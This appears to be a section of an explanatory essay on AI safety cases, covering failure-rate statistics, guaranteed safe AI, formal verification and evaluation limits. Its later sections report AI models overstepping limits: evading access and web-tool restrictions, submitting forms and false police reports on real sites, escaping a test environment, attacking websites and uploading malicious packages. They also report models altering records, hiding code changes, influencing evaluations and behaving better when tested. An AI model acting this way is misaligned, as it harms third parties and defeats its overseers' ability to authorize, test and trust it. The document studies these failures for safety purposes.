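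Few such failures would be catastrophes, and a developer can add further safeguards to catch them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers combine failure rates. If two filters each miss one harmful request in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both miss only one in a million. Multiplying the rates this way works better for accidents than for attacks, because an attacker looks for requests that both filters miss.

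Dalrymple and colleagues also use the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without needing its test driver. They say its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. "Probably" means about 63% confidence here, since a car with exactly that failure rate would complete the test 37% of the time. They add that even this conclusion could stop being true if other drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars.

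### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in powerful systems. They propose "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts:

- A **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

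One example is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could be used to make pathogens or toxic chemicals. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease, and the verifier checks that each approved sequence poses a risk below a set limit.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would capture everything people might want in every situation. A pool of human judges, like the one planned for the bird-or-bicycle contest, is at level 1. The paper ranks verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Automated red-teaming is at level 4, and strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the developer knows how much remains unchecked.

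The guarantee from a proof of this kind depends on how accurate its world model is. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proven to meet its specification for n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and n is a million, that lower bound is only about 37%.

### Objections and replies

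Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that many papers claim too much for formal verification. He still supports it as one method among several.

His first objection is that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for existing verification tools. Treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the problem but make the conclusions irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues' approach can avoid verifying the network by having the verifier check each output before anyone acts on it. For the DNA screener, this means proving something about one sequence at a time, without analyzing how the network selected it.

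Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time examining specific threats directly. He says that proving DNA is safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't yet know what much of our genetic material does.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the general worry that the world is too complex to model:

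1. A world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount.
2. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.
3. An AI system that could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would itself need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible.

The third reply is the weakest, because an attacker only needs to understand the world well enough for one plan to work, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan. The second reply is correct, but conventional safety cases also state their assumptions, so it isn't an argument against Hatfield-Dodds's preference for studying threats directly.

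A more practical reply is to prove narrower claims. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably can't make listed pathogens, which is much easier than proving that any sequence is harmless. They also suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

Max Tegmark, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, is more ambitious. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a program that extracted an addition algorithm from a neural network and rewrote it as ordinary code. His team then proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. He calls this a toy example but thinks the approach can be extended. He would also make it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds.

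### Where a specification exists

Proofs about ordinary software have become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take years of expert work.

The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running small test programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 of these test programs, no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 10^150,000,000 such inputs, so testing could never cover a noticeable fraction of them.

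The proofs also have a world model, which is a mathematical description of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover other processors, hardware faults or programs that use the libraries in other ways. They also don't show that a library gives correct answers, since a program that always returned zero would pass.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the same point in *The proof is in the spec* about another project, in which a Claude model translated part of Anthropic's software into formal mathematics and found real bugs. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Although they work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, the digit classifier's valid but unhelpful certificate supports their argument.

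Nobody has a formal specification for "doesn't help anyone build a weapon", as they do for "doesn't crash", which suits almost any program. Proofs can still strengthen a safety case by ruling out some ordinary errors in the software around a model. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, for example, a bug let text through after the filter had flagged it. The rule "send nothing after a flag" is easy to specify, and a proof that the software follows it would hold whatever prompt an attacker used.

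### Failures without an attacker

All the threat models so far involve someone trying to make a system fail. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes failures that need no attacker. During tests and internal work, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

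Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases it has found minimal. It has nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

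These tasks contained little that a filter for dangerous requests would block. The failure was what the model did, and recognizing it requires facts outside the text, such as whether a website is real and whether anyone authorized the model to submit the form. A safety case limited to misuse could be correct and still not cover such events.

Earlier incidents were more serious. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, or about one per 47,000. A later search of 481 million transcripts found four cases, or one per 120 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The two rates differ by a factor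 of about 2,500, mostly because the second search included far more transcripts. Neither rate predicts how often this would happen in ordinary use, because all four cases came from tests built by one outside company.

In those tests, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. One model uploaded a malicious software package, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. A formal guarantee that assumed "no internet access" would likewise have failed because its world model would have been wrong.

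### Models that behave differently when tested

In July 2026, Anthropic also published case studies of models working against their users' instructions, for example by altering records, hiding a change to code or influencing an evaluation. If a model can recognize tests and behaves better during them, clean test results are much weaker evidence of how it behaves in use.

The rule of three shows how much less clean tests establish when a model can recognize them. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't think it is being tested, and it recognizes 99% of tests. Then only about 10,000 of a million clean tests could have revealed misbehavior, so the upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use rises from three per million to three per 10,000. At a billion queries a day, that allows up to 300,000 daily failures instead of 3,000. If the model recognizes every test, the tests provide no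 bound, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. The tester usually doesn't know what share of tests the model recognizes.

Training on test-like situations could produce good behaviour only in those situations, even if the model has no plan to behave differently elsewhere. Conversely, a model that believes it is in a simulation may take risks that it would avoid in reality. Certificates avoid the problem because they hold whether or not an input looks like a test.

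Clymer and colleagues include this issue among the premises of their safety case. They argue that a model with its own goals would be unlikely to want to help novices cause large-scale harm, and that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The first argument is reasonable for misuse, but it doesn't help with sabotage, where the model's own goals are the danger. The second relies on an experiment from 2024, so a developer would need new evidence for each more capable model.

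They also dismiss rare cases in which the model fails of its own accord, partly because they assume their hypothetical assistant can't cause large-scale harm by itself. Models broke into real companies' systems during tests in the past year, so a developer would have to defend that assumption with evidence about its own model and the tools that model can use.
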